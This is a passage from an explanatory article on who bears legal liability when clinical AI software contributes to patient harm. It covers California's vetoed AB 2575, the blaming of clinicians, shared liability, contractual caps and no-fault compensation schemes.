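California already stops defendants from arguing that an AI system caused harm autonomously. AB 2575 would also have stopped developers and hospitals from arguing that a clinician's failure to override the software was a superseding cause. Developers and hospitals could still have presented evidence of the clinician's share of the fault (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *AB 2575*, 2026). In the woman's case, the developer could have argued that the doctor was 60% to blame,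 but not that the doctor's mistake freed it from all liability.

The bill would also have banned employers from punishing workers solely for relying on software or overriding it. The union National Nurses United argued that the bill would keep companies from scapegoating health workers. Doctors' and hospitals' associations opposed it as too broad. The hospitals also objected that it would have prevented them from disciplining a worker whose override harmed a patient, according to the California Hospital Association's *Bill Tracker*. The amended text, however, preserved each worker's duty to meet the standard of care.

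Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on September 30. According to Holland & Knight, he objected that the test of whether an employer acted "solely" because of an override was impractical, and that the state's labour commissioner lacked the medical expertise to judge standards of care. Both objections concern the ban on retaliation, so legislators could reintroduce the limit on the superseding-cause defence by itself without raising either one.

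### Should the clinician carry the blame?

Giorgetti and colleagues warn that clinicians can become a "liability sponge", taking blame that belongs to developers and hospitals. A doctor cannot inspect the training data or test the model on thousands of patients, and usually doesn't choose its threshold. The EU's human oversight requirement could make this worse if courts treat whoever oversees the software as responsible for everything it does. *Radiologist burnout* cites a European survey of radiologists in which 41% thought the radiologist would bear legal responsibility for harm involving AI, while another 41% favoured sharing it with the manufacturer.

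The argument for holding clinicians responsible is that they are the last people who can stop an error, and often the only ones who have seen the patient. A doctor who could blame the software might stop checking it. The California Board of Behavioral Sciences (2026), which licenses therapists, had a related worry that an early version of AB 2575 might free employees from professional accountability and put it all on the employer.

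Holding clinicians responsible can make them more careful only about errors they can notice. The threat of a lawsuit might make the doctor recheck the woman's blood pressure, but it cannot help the doctor discover that the model works badly in patients with flu-like symptoms. If the mock-juror studies are right, it may also push the doctor towards following the software. The better rule is to hold each party responsible for what it controls: the doctor for her examination, the hospital for testing, thresholds and workload, and the developer for the model and its warnings.

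#### Sharing liability

Courts can already divide damages between several defendants, but the developer pays a share only if the family can prove a defect. Several proposals would strengthen the family's case against the developer. Manatt Health describes a draft federal bill, the Trump America AI Act, that would give developers a duty of care and make them share liability for reasonably foreseeable harm with the organisations that use their systems. States introduced about 20 bills on AI liability in 2026, but none had passed by the middle of the year. One, in Missouri, would instead have increased clinicians' liability by making excessive reliance on AI a form of malpractice.

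A shared-liability law would also need to address contracts that cap what a hospital can recover from the developer. In the example of the $2 million award, the developer's 40% share would be $800,000, but the hospital could recover only $150,000 if the cap still applied. Banning such caps would probably raise the price of software, but it would also make developers account for the cost of injuries when deciding how much to spend on preventing them.

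#### Compensation without fault

A no-fault scheme would pay harmed patients without anyone having to prove who was negligent. New Zealand compensates people for many treatment injuries this way, and the US has a fund for vaccine injuries, financed by a tax on each dose. A similar fund for decision support could collect a small fee for each patient the software assesses.

The woman's family would no longer have to prove that the doctor, hospital or developer did anything wrong. They would still have to show that the late treatment caused her death, and on the figures above there is only a 33% chance that it did. The fund would need a more generous rule, such as paying a third of the full amount whenever the chance is one in three.

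The main objection to a compensation fund is that developers who pay the same fee regardless of claims have less reason to improve their products. The fund could charge more for software that has more claims than expected for the number of patients it assesses and how sick they are. Clinicians might also report errors more openly if a report could not lead to a lawsuit against them.
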